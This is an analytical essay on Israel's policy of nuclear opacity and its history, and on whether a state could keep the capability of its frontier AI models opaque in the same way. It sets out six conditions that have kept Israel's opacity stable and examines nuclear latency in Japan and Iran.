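# Nuclear Opacity and the Concealment of Frontier AI Capability: Where the Comparison Fails

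## What nuclear opacity is, and what concealing AI capability would mean

Nuclear opacity is a state's refusal to acknowledge nuclear weapons that others widely believe or know it has. Israel is the standard case. Its government started a nuclear programme in the 1950s. In *Israel*, a chapter on the country's nuclear strategy, the historian Avner Cohen writes that it quietly acquired a weapon in the late 1960s. No Israeli government has officially confirmed this.

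Outsiders still estimate the size of Israel's nuclear arsenal. The Nuclear Notebook, a regular survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put it at about 90 warheads in November 2026, the same as five years earlier, according to The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026). The survey also cites an estimate that Israel may have accumulated 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough in principle for 160 to 250 weapons.

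The United States, Israel's closest ally, also avoids publicly confirming that Israel has nuclear weapons. In June 2026, members of a US congressional committee asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the weapons. He replied that "most of the world assesses that they do" exist, that Israel had never publicly acknowledged them, and that he could answer more fully in a classified session (Aydogan, 2026, *Rubio dodges Israel nuclear question, pushes for ‘classified’ setting*). Even asking was unusual. A month earlier, 30 Democrats had written to Rubio demanding an end to the silence, and The National treats that letter as breaking a norm.

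Silence about nuclear weapons can matter even when nearly everyone believes they exist. Before India and Pakistan tested openly in 1998, foreign governments already knew of or suspected their small arsenals. An essay in E-International Relations argues that the tests still changed how other states saw the two countries and seriously damaged the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of the bomb. Neighbours can live with a credible rumour more easily than with an announcement, which puts pressure on them to respond. The nuclear-policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) similarly argues that Israel's silence, which rests on a tacit bargain with Washington, eased the pressure on Egypt to seek a bomb of its own.

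Artificial intelligence now raises a version of the same problem. A government might come to regard the most capable AI system in its territory as a strategic asset and prefer that rivals not know what the system can do. Whether the government could then behave as Israel has depends on what it would be hiding and which kind of hiding we mean. Everyday speech and much of the scholarly literature do not distinguish between several kinds.

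### Secrecy, opacity, non-answers and bluff

Secrecy means keeping others from knowing a fact, and Israel's nuclear policy began that way. NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran’s nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own* reports that Israel opened the nuclear research centre near Dimona in 1958, hid the work for a decade and told American officials that the site was a textile factory. Such a cover story works only while its audience doesn't know the truth. Once foreign governments had worked out what Dimona was for, Israel needed another way to avoid talking about it.

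South Africa kept up its denial for much longer. In August 1977 Soviet and then American intelligence spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and President Jimmy Carter announced that the South African government had assured him it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives. It went on to build six weapons. It then dismantled them, joined the NPT in July 1991 as a state without nuclear arms, and admitted the programme only on 24 March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk described it to parliament. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count this as the only arsenal that a country has built and then dismantled. Foreign governments had suspected South Africa for years, but outsiders did not know how many weapons it had, and its official answer was false. Israel later declined to answer instead, and a government that has only done that has no false denial to retract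 if someone finds its weapons.

A state can maintain opacity even after secrecy has failed. Israel's formula is a promise not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 2010 an official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission told the newspaper *Haaretz* that Israel "neither adds to nor subtracts from this statement", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' notice of Cohen's book on the policy. Harden (1997), in *Israeli Nuclear Weapons and War in the Middle East*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports two readings of the formula. One is that the American and Soviet navies had already introduced such weapons to the region. The other is that to "introduce" a weapon means to declare it or threaten with it in public, in which case Israel could own any number of warheads and still be telling the truth. When a CNN interviewer pressed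 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu for a yes or no, he repeated the formula and added, "It's as good an answer as you're going to get" (quoted in TRT World's *Israel should declare its nukes*).

Israel withholds official public acknowledgement that the capability exists. Unofficial remarks do not count as acknowledgement, however senior the speaker. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), refers readers to remarks on the arsenal by Carter and the former secretary of state Colin Powell, both long out of office when they made them. In November 2023 a serving Israeli minister, Amichai Eliyahu, spoke of dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza. Horovitz, in *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs*, calls this a seeming admission, but the policy continued.

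A rule to neither confirm nor deny looks similar but works differently. Whoever follows it always gives the same non-answer, whether or not the thing in question exists. During the Cold War, the US Navy carried nuclear weapons on some of its ships and would not discuss which. Giving the same reply for every ship protected the secret, because if the Navy had said "no" for the unarmed ships and "no comment" for the rest, "no comment" would have meant yes. Such a rule can strain an alliance, as it did with New Zealand. New Zealand's government decided in the 1980s to keep nuclear-armed ships out of its ports, and in early 1985 it turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the US government would not state whether the ship was armed, and could not do so without undermining the rule for the whole fleet. The United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand in 1986, and New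 Zealand wrote its ban into law the next year. The Navy has since taken nuclear weapons off its surface ships under a declared policy, but it still will not discuss whether any particular ship carries them.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a given ship carries nuclear weapons. If the Navy is certain to reply "no comment" whether or not the ship is armed, the observer's estimate should stay at 30%. Listeners have always learned something from Israel's formula, since Israel has only one arsenal to be silent about and most countries without nuclear weapons simply say that they have none. Israel can accept that because it wants its enemies to believe it has the weapons.

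Ambiguity means real doubt in others' minds about a state's capability or intentions, and a bluff is an attempt to make them believe in a capability that the state lacks. Iraq before 2003 involved both. Other states had good reason to be suspicious. Cohen (1995) describes the Middle East in July 1990 as on the brink of its most dangerous nuclear spiral yet, driven by Iraq's programme. United Nations inspectors dismantled that programme after the Gulf War of 1991, but Iraq had obstructed and deceived them so often that few governments trusted its account of what was left. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear effort. In December Iraq formally declared that it had no such weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the team sent to find the weapons,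 reported that there were no stockpiles and that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to keep believing that Iraq had such weapons. If so, the United States was receiving both his bluff to Iran and his denials to the UN.

Journalists, including Horovitz, usually call Israel's policy "nuclear ambiguity". The word fits the details of the arsenal but not really its existence, which hardly anyone doubts. Horovitz reports that the Nuclear Notebook's researchers found the sophistication of the weapons "challenging to assess". They lean towards fairly simple boosted fission designs but cannot rule out hydrogen bombs. It is quite ordinary for a country to keep such details secret. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), who estimate the world's arsenals each year, note that every nuclear-armed country closely guards its exact number of weapons.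 France and Britain are secretive about their bombs but not opaque, because they acknowledge having them.

### What an opaque state refrains from doing

The phrase "opaque proliferation" dates from 1987, when the analyst Benjamin Frankel used it in a magazine essay. Cohen and Frankel (1990), in *Opaque nuclear proliferation*, developed it into a general account of how a newer group of states (Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa) had pursued the bomb. They described such states by a list of features rather than a one-line definition. Harden lists seven features, and the table shows Israel's practice beside each.

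| Feature of an opaque state | Israel's practice |
|---|---|
| No nuclear test | Levi Eshkol, prime minister from 1963 to 1969, prohibited a full-yield test (Cohen) |
| Denial of possession | Officials repeat the "introduce" formula and go no further |
| No direct nuclear threats | Israel has never made an explicit one (Cohen) |
| No public military doctrine for the weapons | Israel has published none |
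| No military deployment | Researchers think the warheads lie disassembled in underground stores, away from the air bases (The National) |
| No open debate about costs and benefits | Military censors make the press attribute any mention of the weapons to "foreign sources" (Cohen) |
| Insulation of the nuclear organisations from the armed forces and the rest of government | Only a few officials knew the whole programme, and some of the money came from outside official channels (Harden) |

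The absence of a test is especially important. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, explains that the first test has traditionally marked the moment a country "goes nuclear", and that the NPT wrote this into law by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. A test is also hard to dispute, because other countries can detect an explosion of several kilotons. Yet a state can have a working weapon without testing it. The United States, for example, had never tested the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. A state can therefore own a nuclear weapon without crossing the best-known threshold for going nuclear.

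"Denial" is an imprecise word for the second feature, at least for Israel, which carefully avoids both confirming and denying that it has nuclear weapons. The fifth feature is also less strict than it sounds, because opacity leaves plenty of room for hints. Israeli submarines that may be able to launch nuclear weapons have sometimes sailed through the Suez Canal, which the Notebook interprets as a probable signal to Iran. During the 2026 war with Iran, the army cleared for publication a photograph of one of these submarines on the surface.

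Harden objects that the list lumps together matters that merely happen to coincide. He separates three of them: how well a state keeps its programme secret (his narrower meaning of "opacity"), what it declares, and how close to ready it keeps the weapons. His terms have not replaced Cohen and Frankel's, and this report uses "opacity" in its usual sense of non-acknowledgement. But his distinction is useful because a government controls these things to different degrees. It decides what to declare but can only try to keep its programme secret, and Harden observes that this is less likely to succeed as the years pass and more people work on the programme.

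He also points out that a perfectly concealed weapon deters nobody, which limits the value of secrecy for any nuclear state. A state that wants deterrence without the penalties of an announcement has to let others learn of its weapons without officially acknowledging them. On this view, most of the seven features serve the second one. A test, a threat, a published doctrine or a parliamentary debate would each force the government to admit to the weapons or tell an obvious lie, so an opaque state avoids them. To copy Israel with AI, a government would need to work out what it must avoid doing to escape the same choice.

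### The AI terms

An AI model is a large file containing numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how the model responds to a user's input. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program processes enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Nothing in the nuclear world corresponds closely to this, because a thief who copied a bomb's blueprint would still need to obtain plutonium.

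Training takes computing power, or compute, which engineers often measure by counting individual arithmetic operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion (10^15) operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations if they ran at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The resulting weights fit on a few hard drives, but the chips fill a building and need a correspondingly large power supply.

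A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest any developer has reached. A model loses this label as better ones appear. Developers choose the data and the amount of compute used to train a model, but they do not know in advance what it will be able to do. To find out, they and outside testers run evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks such as solving mathematics problems or finding security flaws in software.

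Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its organisation, before or without releasing it to the public. Staff might have it write code, run experiments or help design its successor. This term matters most for concealment because the best model in the world may be one that no customer has seen.

### Four things a state might hide

The simplest thing to conceal is that a project exists at all. Companies advertise the frontier models they sell, so a hidden project would more likely be a government's own, or a classified arrangement with a company whose public business went on as before. This would be secrecy like that around Dimona, but states would have a motive for it that they mostly lack with nuclear weapons. An undiscovered AI model could still do research, write software and break into foreign networks for its owner, whereas Harden's undiscovered bomb is useless until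 somebody fears it. A state might therefore be content with plain secrecy while it lasted, and would need opacity only after a leak or if it wanted rivals to be afraid.

A state could also let the project be known but hide how capable its best model is. The nearest nuclear parallel is the design and yield of warheads, which states with declared arsenals routinely keep secret. A developer could keep its evaluation results private, use its strongest model only internally, or release a weaker version and let people assume it was the best available. If officials declared that nothing better existed, they would be issuing a denial, as South Africa did, rather than staying silent. They could also bluff by exaggerating the model's capability. They could refuse to confirm or deny anything, but they would have to adopt that rule early and apply it to everything. If a developer has announced its last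 ten models and then declines to comment on the eleventh, rivals will conclude that it is concealing one.

A state's lead in AI depends on what its rival has, whereas the size of a nuclear arsenal does not. A state can measure its own model, but it can't measure its lead without knowing its rival's best model, which the rival may also be hiding. Suppose, artificially, that all models could be placed on a single scale marked in months of progress, and that both states can see the best public model. State A has an undisclosed model nine months ahead of the public one. Those nine months are A's hidden lead, the gap between its best undisclosed model and the best model its rivals know of. State B has an undisclosed model seven months ahead of the public one, so A's true lead over B is two months. If each state assumes the other has nothing beyond the public model, A believes it is nine months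 ahead, and B believes it is seven months ahead when it is actually behind. Beliefs about the lead may also matter more than beliefs about capability, because a state that thinks a rival is about to pull decisively ahead has a reason to interfere. The proposed regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would rest on threats of such sabotage.

Finally, a model's military use can stay hidden even when everything else about it is public. People may subscribe to a model and read its evaluation scores without knowing whether an air force uses it to choose targets or an intelligence agency uses it to find flaws in a neighbour's power grid. The Navy's old rule transfers most easily to this case. A defence ministry could decline to discuss which of its systems contain which model, and give the same reply about every system, including those that contain none. It might also face the same difficulty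 as the Navy. An ally that barred certain uses of AI from its bases or from joint operations would want an assurance about each system, which the ministry could not give without breaking the rule.

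## Why Israel's open secret has lasted

Israel still refuses to acknowledge its nuclear weapons, despite repeated disclosures about them. American officials suspected by the end of 1968 that the country had the bomb, and in 1986 a London newspaper printed photographs from inside the plant that made the plutonium. The policy survived because by then it had become an arrangement between Israel and the United States about what each would say and do. It no longer depended on keeping the weapons secret, and both governments preferred it to the alternatives.

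### The argument over "introduce"

Israel's promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the region predates the arrangement. Shimon Peres, then deputy defence minister, improvised it in April 1963 when President John F. Kennedy asked him about the country's nuclear intentions. Levi Eshkol later made it a formal declaration as prime minister, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Israel Nuclear Overview* treats that declaration as the root of today's policy. In 1965 Israel and the United States included the promise in a memorandum of understanding, without defining "introduce".

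The vagueness caused little trouble while American diplomats could believe that Israel had no weapons. In January 1968, according to a State Department paper, officials were still "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that Israel had not begun a weapons programme. Some people in the CIA had thought otherwise since 1966 but had not told the State Department, according to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, a guide to the declassified record.

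The question became pressing that year, when the NPT opened for signature and Israel asked to buy 50 F-4 Phantom fighter-bombers. Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defence who handled the sale, hoped to use it to bring Israel into the treaty. He negotiated with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador and later its prime minister. Article 3 of Warnke's draft agreement would have let Americans check Israel's compliance with its pledge at sites besides the Dimona reactor, which they already visited.

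Rabin rejected it on 8 November. The US State Department's official minutes, *Memorandum of Conversation*, record him reading out a statement that Israel had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel, not even for 50 Phantoms". He also disliked the word "inspect", because Americans came to Dimona on visits and a visitor is a guest. Warnke offered to change the word. Rabin answered that the two countries already had an agreement. Warnke pointed out that it did not cover the places where Israel was building missiles, after which the minutes note nervous laughter from the Israelis.

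Israeli representatives went over Warnke's head to the White House, which had him drop the memorandum. On 12 November he tried instead to find out what the pledge meant. Rabin argued that nobody could count an untested device as a weapon, so a country that had not tested a weapon had not introduced one. Warnke replied that the United States had used the Hiroshima bomb without testing it first. Cohen and Burr (2006), in *Israel crosses the threshold*, describe Rabin's standard as requiring that a state both test a weapon and publicly declare it. Warnke told one of them years later that on hearing this he realised Israel already had the bomb. His inference was fair, because a government without weapons would have lost nothing by agreeing that "introduce" meant "possess".

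The two men settled the matter in separate letters. On 22 November Rabin repeated the formula and promised that Israel would not use American-supplied aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Warnke replied, in a letter printed in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introducing them. Rabin then telephoned, worried that the wording implied Israel had accepted this definition, and Warnke agreed to change his last sentence. The sale went ahead on a promise that the two governments openly interpreted differently.

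### What Nixon and Meir agreed

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. On 15 February Warnke warned the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that Israel might already have nuclear weapons or be very close, and urged a sustained effort to stop it. Laird agreed. Joseph Sisco, who ran Middle Eastern affairs at the State Department, shared the alarm but doubted that the United States could do much. He thought that real pressure would have to be public and would cause an uproar at home, and that half-measures would achieve nothing.

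Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret review that April. Cohen and Burr show that he restricted it to a few senior people and excluded both the arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose staff made the visits to Dimona. At a meeting in June, the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, suggested a compromise. If Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy weapons, he said, "we could live with a secret research and development program".

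Kissinger went further in a memo to Nixon on 19 July, which Ynet quotes. He wrote that the Israelis plainly took their pledge to allow them to possess nuclear weapons, so long as they did not test, deploy or publicize them. He suggested that Washington's minimum aim might be to keep Israeli possession from becoming an established international fact. Both countries have followed a policy close to this since.

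Officials below Nixon still pressed Israel for more. On 29 July Packard and Elliot Richardson, the undersecretary of state, asked Rabin where Israel stood on the NPT, whether "non-introduction" meant "non-possession", and whether Israel would hold back its Jericho missile for three years. Nixon had already decided against using the Phantoms as a threat, so they had nothing to bargain with. Rabin put them off until Prime Minister Golda Meir came to Washington.

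Meir and Nixon talked alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969, while Kissinger was in another meeting. Nixon later said he had dictated a record, but nobody has found one. "I could not quote him then, and I will not quote him now," Meir said in later years. According to Nixon's briefing papers, Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", and the world would hold the United States responsible if it came to know Israel as a nuclear power. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably admitted, outright or by implication, that Israel had the capability. After such an admission, it would have been absurd to ask her to promise that Israel would not possess nuclear weapons.

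Historians have inferred the terms mostly from what the two governments did next. Israel would not test, declare or show off its weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the NPT. The US State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969) records that Rabin delivered his government's formal answers on 15 October. Israel promised not to become a "nuclear power", but it would not promise to do without nuclear weapons. Kissinger found a way to accept this. Because the NPT did not define what it meant to "manufacture" or "acquire" a weapon, Washington could state for the record that it assumed Israel would remain a non-nuclear state in the treaty's sense.

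### Vanunu and the official slips

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona until 1985, smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs. The next year he gave them to the *Sunday Times*, along with a long account of his work. The paper had nuclear specialists check his story, and on 5 October 1986 it described an underground plant that separated plutonium. It estimated that Israel had enough for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed. By then Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome and kidnapped him. An Israeli court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage.

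A plain secret could not have survived Vanunu's disclosures. People who had only believed that Israel had the bomb could now see pictures of the workshop, and Israel all but confirmed his account by prosecuting him. Yet Israel kept repeating its formula, and the United States kept declining to comment. The 1969 understanding did not depend on what the press reported. Israel had still not openly tested a weapon or announced one, so neither government had a reason to behave differently.

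The policy has also survived a prime minister's carelessness. In December 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, speaking to German television, included Israel in a list of nuclear-armed countries. Arms Control Wonk's *Israel's bomb*, a collection of posts on the arsenal, describes him as "in effect confirming" that Israel had the weapons. His office still insisted that nothing had changed. In 2015 the Pentagon released a 1987 report that, according to The Nation, also "essentially confirms" that Israel had them.

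In the CNN interview in which he would not answer yes or no, Netanyahu said that Israel had always promised not to introduce the weapons, "so we haven't introduced it" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Who Is the Real Nuclear Threat?*, 2018). That claim is true under Rabin's definition of "introduce" but false under Warnke's.

### Six conditions of stable opacity

Israel's policy has depended on six conditions. A government that wanted to treat AI the same way would need to reproduce them or find substitutes.

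1. A recognisable line not to cross. Both governments could expect to know if Israel tested a weapon or announced one. Possession offered no such line. In 1969 American intelligence could not tell whether Israel had finished bombs or was hours away from having them, and Sisco thought it might keep every component at hand and leave only the final assembly and testing undone. A ban on possession would have left the two governments arguing about whether a set of parts on a shelf was a weapon.

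2. A powerful partner who prefers silence. Cohen said in May 2026 that Israel could not have kept the policy up for decades without the United States, according to Ynet's *Democratic congressmen demand Trump break silence on Israel’s nuclear arsenal*. The American habit runs deep. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) notes that a Senate committee's 61-page report of 2008 on avoiding a nuclear arms race in the Middle East had chapters on Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey, and left Israel's arsenal to a footnote. Bryan Siebert, who had run the protection of nuclear weapons secrets at the US Department of Energy, remembered a two-cubic-foot stack of government papers on Israel's programme. After he retired in 2004 he asked the department for information about it. The reply, quoted in the Stop the War Coalition's *Don't mention Israel's 47 year old nuclear elephant in the room*, was that it could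 "neither confirm nor deny" that any existed.

Pakistan's case shows what can happen when the partner loses interest. A 1985 US law made aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that it had no nuclear device. Presidents did so while they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In October 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, George H. W. Bush declined to certify, and the aid stopped. Pakistan had moved closer to a finished weapon by then, but the United States also needed its help much less.

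3. Legal and diplomatic costs that acknowledgement or testing would bring. Two American laws, the Symington Amendment of 1976 and the Glenn Amendment of 1977, cut off aid to countries that trade in certain nuclear technology without international safeguards. The Glenn Amendment also penalises any country outside the NPT's five recognised nuclear powers that explodes a device, and the United States used it against India and Pakistan in 1998. Opponents of disclosure say that a formal American finding about Israel would end its aid automatically. The laws do not clearly support them, because they turn on transfers and explosions rather than possession, and France had supplied Dimona long before Congress passed either one. An Israeli test would be much harder to excuse than an Israeli statement.

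Israel would still face serious consequences if it acknowledged its weapons. Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program confronts a new* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, mentions sanctions and arms embargoes as possible results. It also predicts questions about the bomb's origins, including whether Israel took hundreds of pounds of weapons-grade uranium that went missing from a Pennsylvania plant in the 1960s, as some American intelligence officials believed. Israel does not violate the NPT by having weapons, because it never signed the treaty, but it could join only by giving them up. The United States would also have to explain why it arms a nuclear state outside the treaty while telling that state's neighbours to stay inside it.

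4. Rivals who also gain from silence. In the 1960s President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt threatened a preventive war if Israel built the bomb. While Israel admitted nothing, he and his successors did not have to choose between carrying out the threat and visibly backing down. The evidence for this condition is thinner than for the others, because we mostly have to infer what Arab leaders were thinking. They have hardly been quiet, either. Egypt has campaigned for decades for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. But it also ratified the NPT in 1981 without waiting for Israel.

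5. Domestic censorship. The rule that Israeli journalists must attribute the arsenal to "foreign sources" has had prosecutions behind it. In 2001 the authorities arrested Yitzhak Yaakov, a retired general who had directed weapons research, after he talked to a journalist about his career. A court gave him a suspended sentence. Police also questioned Cohen at length when he visited Israel that year, after he had published a history of the programme abroad. Israelis can read all about the bomb in foreign books. What censorship prevents is a domestic argument that would oblige a minister to answer.

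6. A small, state-controlled workforce. By Vanunu's account Dimona employed about 2,700 people, of whom only about 150 could enter the underground plant. The state vetted them and could jail them, and no competitor was offering them jobs. Even so, one man with a camera did enormous damage. A small workforce makes leaks rarer, but it does nothing to limit how much a single leak gives away.

Censorship and a small workforce mainly protect details such as how many warheads Israel has and how they work. Both failed in 1986, but opacity continued because neither Washington nor Israel's neighbours wanted to force the issue. India's opacity, by contrast, ended without a leak in 1998, when a new government that had campaigned on bringing nuclear weapons into the armed forces decided to test. Pakistan tested within three weeks. Only Israel has kept an arsenal opaque for this long, and we cannot tell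 from one case which of the six conditions are indispensable.

### The case for ending it

Cohen, who has done more than anyone to document the policy, thinks Israel should move beyond it. In *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), he accepts that the bargain made sense in 1969 but argues that it has become obsolete. It keeps Israel's citizens and most of its parliament from overseeing the gravest decisions their government could make. It also denies Israel recognition as a responsible nuclear power and sets an awkward precedent, since Iran could try to build up a capability behind the same kind of silence. He wants Israel to work out with the United States how to acknowledge the weapons, rather than announce them suddenly.

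Much of the book's argument is persuasive as a complaint about democracy, but it has done less well as a forecast. No Israeli government has tried to change the policy in the sixteen years since the book appeared. A policy that is bad for a country's citizens can still suit the people who would have to change it.

Louis René Beres, an emeritus professor of international law at Purdue University, argues that deterrence can fail even when an enemy is sure that Israel has the bomb, because the enemy may doubt that Israel would use it. It might think the warheads too large for any believable threat, or expect to destroy them on the ground or shoot them down on the way. Beres therefore recommends selective disclosure, in which Israel would reveal enough about the range of its warheads' yields, their protection and their ability to get through defences to remove those doubts, but keep numbers and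 locations secret. But in 2003 a group that he chaired advised Prime Minister Ariel Sharon to keep the ambiguity until an enemy state obtained nuclear weapons.

His point about credibility is sound, but it is hard to show that silence has weakened Israel's deterrence. Iran has fired missiles at Israel despite believing it has nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has struck deep inside Russia, which openly declares its arsenal, so declared weapons do not reliably stop conventional attacks either. Israel can also already hint at what it has by sailing a submarine through the Suez Canal.

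Other critics care more about American policy. SETA, a Turkish think tank, summarises a *Washington Post* article in which proliferation specialists argue that official silence has become meaningless and makes it harder for the United States to prepare for crises in the region. This argument reached Congress in 2026.

### The letter of May 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran together on 28 February 2026. On 4 May, 30 House Democrats wrote to Rubio to ask what the government knew about Israel's nuclear weapons. They were led by Joaquin Castro of Texas, who sits on the foreign affairs and intelligence committees. According to i24NEWS's *30 House Democrats Demand Transparency on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities Amid Iran War* (2026), they asked 11 questions, including whether Israel had told Washington its red lines for nuclear use and whether it had given assurances that it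 would not use the weapons. They wanted answers by 18 May.

The House Democrats argued mainly on practical grounds. American forces were fighting beside a country whose arsenal the US government would not discuss, in a war in which Iranian missiles had already targeted Dimona. They also argued that Washington could not run a coherent policy on Iran's or Saudi Arabia's nuclear programme while ignoring Israel's. *Dozens of US House Democrats demand Trump disclose details about Israel's nuclear* (Hernandez, 2026) lists the old disclosures they used as evidence: Vanunu's revelations, a 1974 American intelligence assessment, and Robert Gates's 2006 Senate testimony. Gates, then awaiting confirmation as defence secretary, named Israel among the nuclear powers surrounding Iran. Ynet reports that some administration officials were also worried, and told the *Washington Post* anonymously that Israel's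 threshold for using nuclear weapons might be lower than Washington had assumed.

The State Department replied on 1 June, two weeks after the deadline. An official wrote that it was longstanding policy not to comment publicly on "specific platforms and postures" and referred Castro to the Israeli government. At the hearing two days later, Rubio said that most of the world thinks Israel has the weapons, but added that the United States does not discuss the matter that way as a feature of its foreign policy. He was unusually frank, but he was describing other people's opinion and did not acknowledge the arsenal himself. Middle East Online's *The death of ambiguity* therefore goes too far in arguing that the war has killed the old policy and that Washington now publicly acknowledges the arsenal.

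Little had changed by late November. Egypt Independent reports that the State Department gave CNN the same sentence about platforms and postures that it had given Castro, while the White House and Netanyahu's office did not answer. Castro told *Haaretz* that the administration still would not give him the most basic information, and that referring him to Israel was nonsense because he wanted an answer from his own government. Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that he intends to use the majority's tools in the next Congress. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Activists Press House for Cuba War Vote* (2026). A majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but the administration can insist on answering in classified sessions, and no committee can make a president acknowledge another country's nuclear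 weapons.

President Donald Trump may unintentionally do more to unsettle the arrangement. In early November he said the United States might cut off its nearly $4 billion in military aid to Israel at the end of the year, because Israel no longer needed it. For decades the risk of losing that money has been among the strongest reasons for both governments to keep quiet. If the aid ends, Israel will have less to lose by acknowledging its nuclear arsenal.

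## A weapon a state has or lacks, and a capability that grows by degrees

Of the six conditions behind Israel's opacity, a recognisable line may be the hardest to reproduce with AI. Israel can decline to say whether it has nuclear weapons because the question has two possible answers and everybody understands both. It is not obvious what the equivalent question about AI would be. The argument that there isn't one runs as follows:

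1. A state can be opaque only about a yes-or-no question, because it has to leave something definite unanswered.
2. A nuclear weapon supplies such a question, since a state either has one or doesn't.
3. AI capability rises by degrees along many scales, and governments have agreed on no point that matters.
4. So a government that refused to confirm or deny having "advanced AI" would be refusing to answer a question with no fixed content.

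The breadth of AI makes the third step plausible. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. She notes the common criticism that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. A model may be very good at finding flaws in software and mediocre at planning a supply route, so a rival would learn very little from a single "yes".

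### States that stop short of a bomb

The claims about the bomb look too simple when applied to states that could build one fairly quickly but have not, a condition scholars call nuclear latency. A latent state is months or years of work away from a weapon, and it can shorten that time gradually.

Japan, for example, had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to a Japanese government figure cited in Global Times' *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, a hostile commentary in a Chinese state newspaper. The commentary estimates that this is enough for some 5,500 warheads, at 8 kilograms each. Most of the material is in other countries, though. A Chinese arms control official quoted in 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential* puts the amount inside Japan at 9.9 tonnes, enough for about 1,200 warheads at the same rate. Global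 Times also quotes a 1969 Japanese foreign ministry document that recommended doing without nuclear weapons while always keeping the economic and technological potential to make them. Yet nobody disputes whether Japan has a bomb. Japan says it doesn't, and even this critic accuses it only of being close to one.

Iran is a harder case. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, the former head of its atomic energy organisation, compared the programme to a set of car parts. Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, he said, but each had its own purpose. Levite and Dalton, in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, take him to be describing everything Iran would need if its leaders decided to build a weapon. They also quote Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, who called Iran "a threshold state".

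Iran's distance from a bomb can be put in numbers. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, while a weapon needs about 90%. That stock contains roughly 265 kilograms of the fissile isotope, uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses 25 kilograms as its rule of thumb for one bomb. This fits the estimate of up to ten bombs that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave in an interview reported in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. He added that it did not mean Iran had a weapon. Inspectors have since lost track of the material, and The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the agency could not rule out that some had gone to other uses.

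Governments that wanted to stop Iran from getting a bomb could not agree on where to draw the line. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) compares President Barack Obama's red line, an Iranian weapon, with Netanyahu's, an Iranian weapons capability. Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu's line treats a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium as essentially a bomb. Analysts had been moving toward the same view for some years, and Hymans had already objected that it would be a serious mistake to judge whether a state had gone nuclear by its quantity of material instead of by a nuclear test. Even a test can leave a state's legal status unclear. North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had made nuclear weapons and tested one in October 2006, but *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold* (Mishra, 2020) finds that international law still gives no clear answer on whether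 it counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Mishra suggests borrowing a working standard from the law on when states recognise one another.

The nuclear line is partly a convention, and governments have argued over it for decades, but all these arguments are about how close a state is to a bomb. Salehi's list of car parts worried people because they knew the assembled car would be a bomb. If a government announced that it had the AI equivalents of an engine and a gearbox, its audience would not know what the parts were for.

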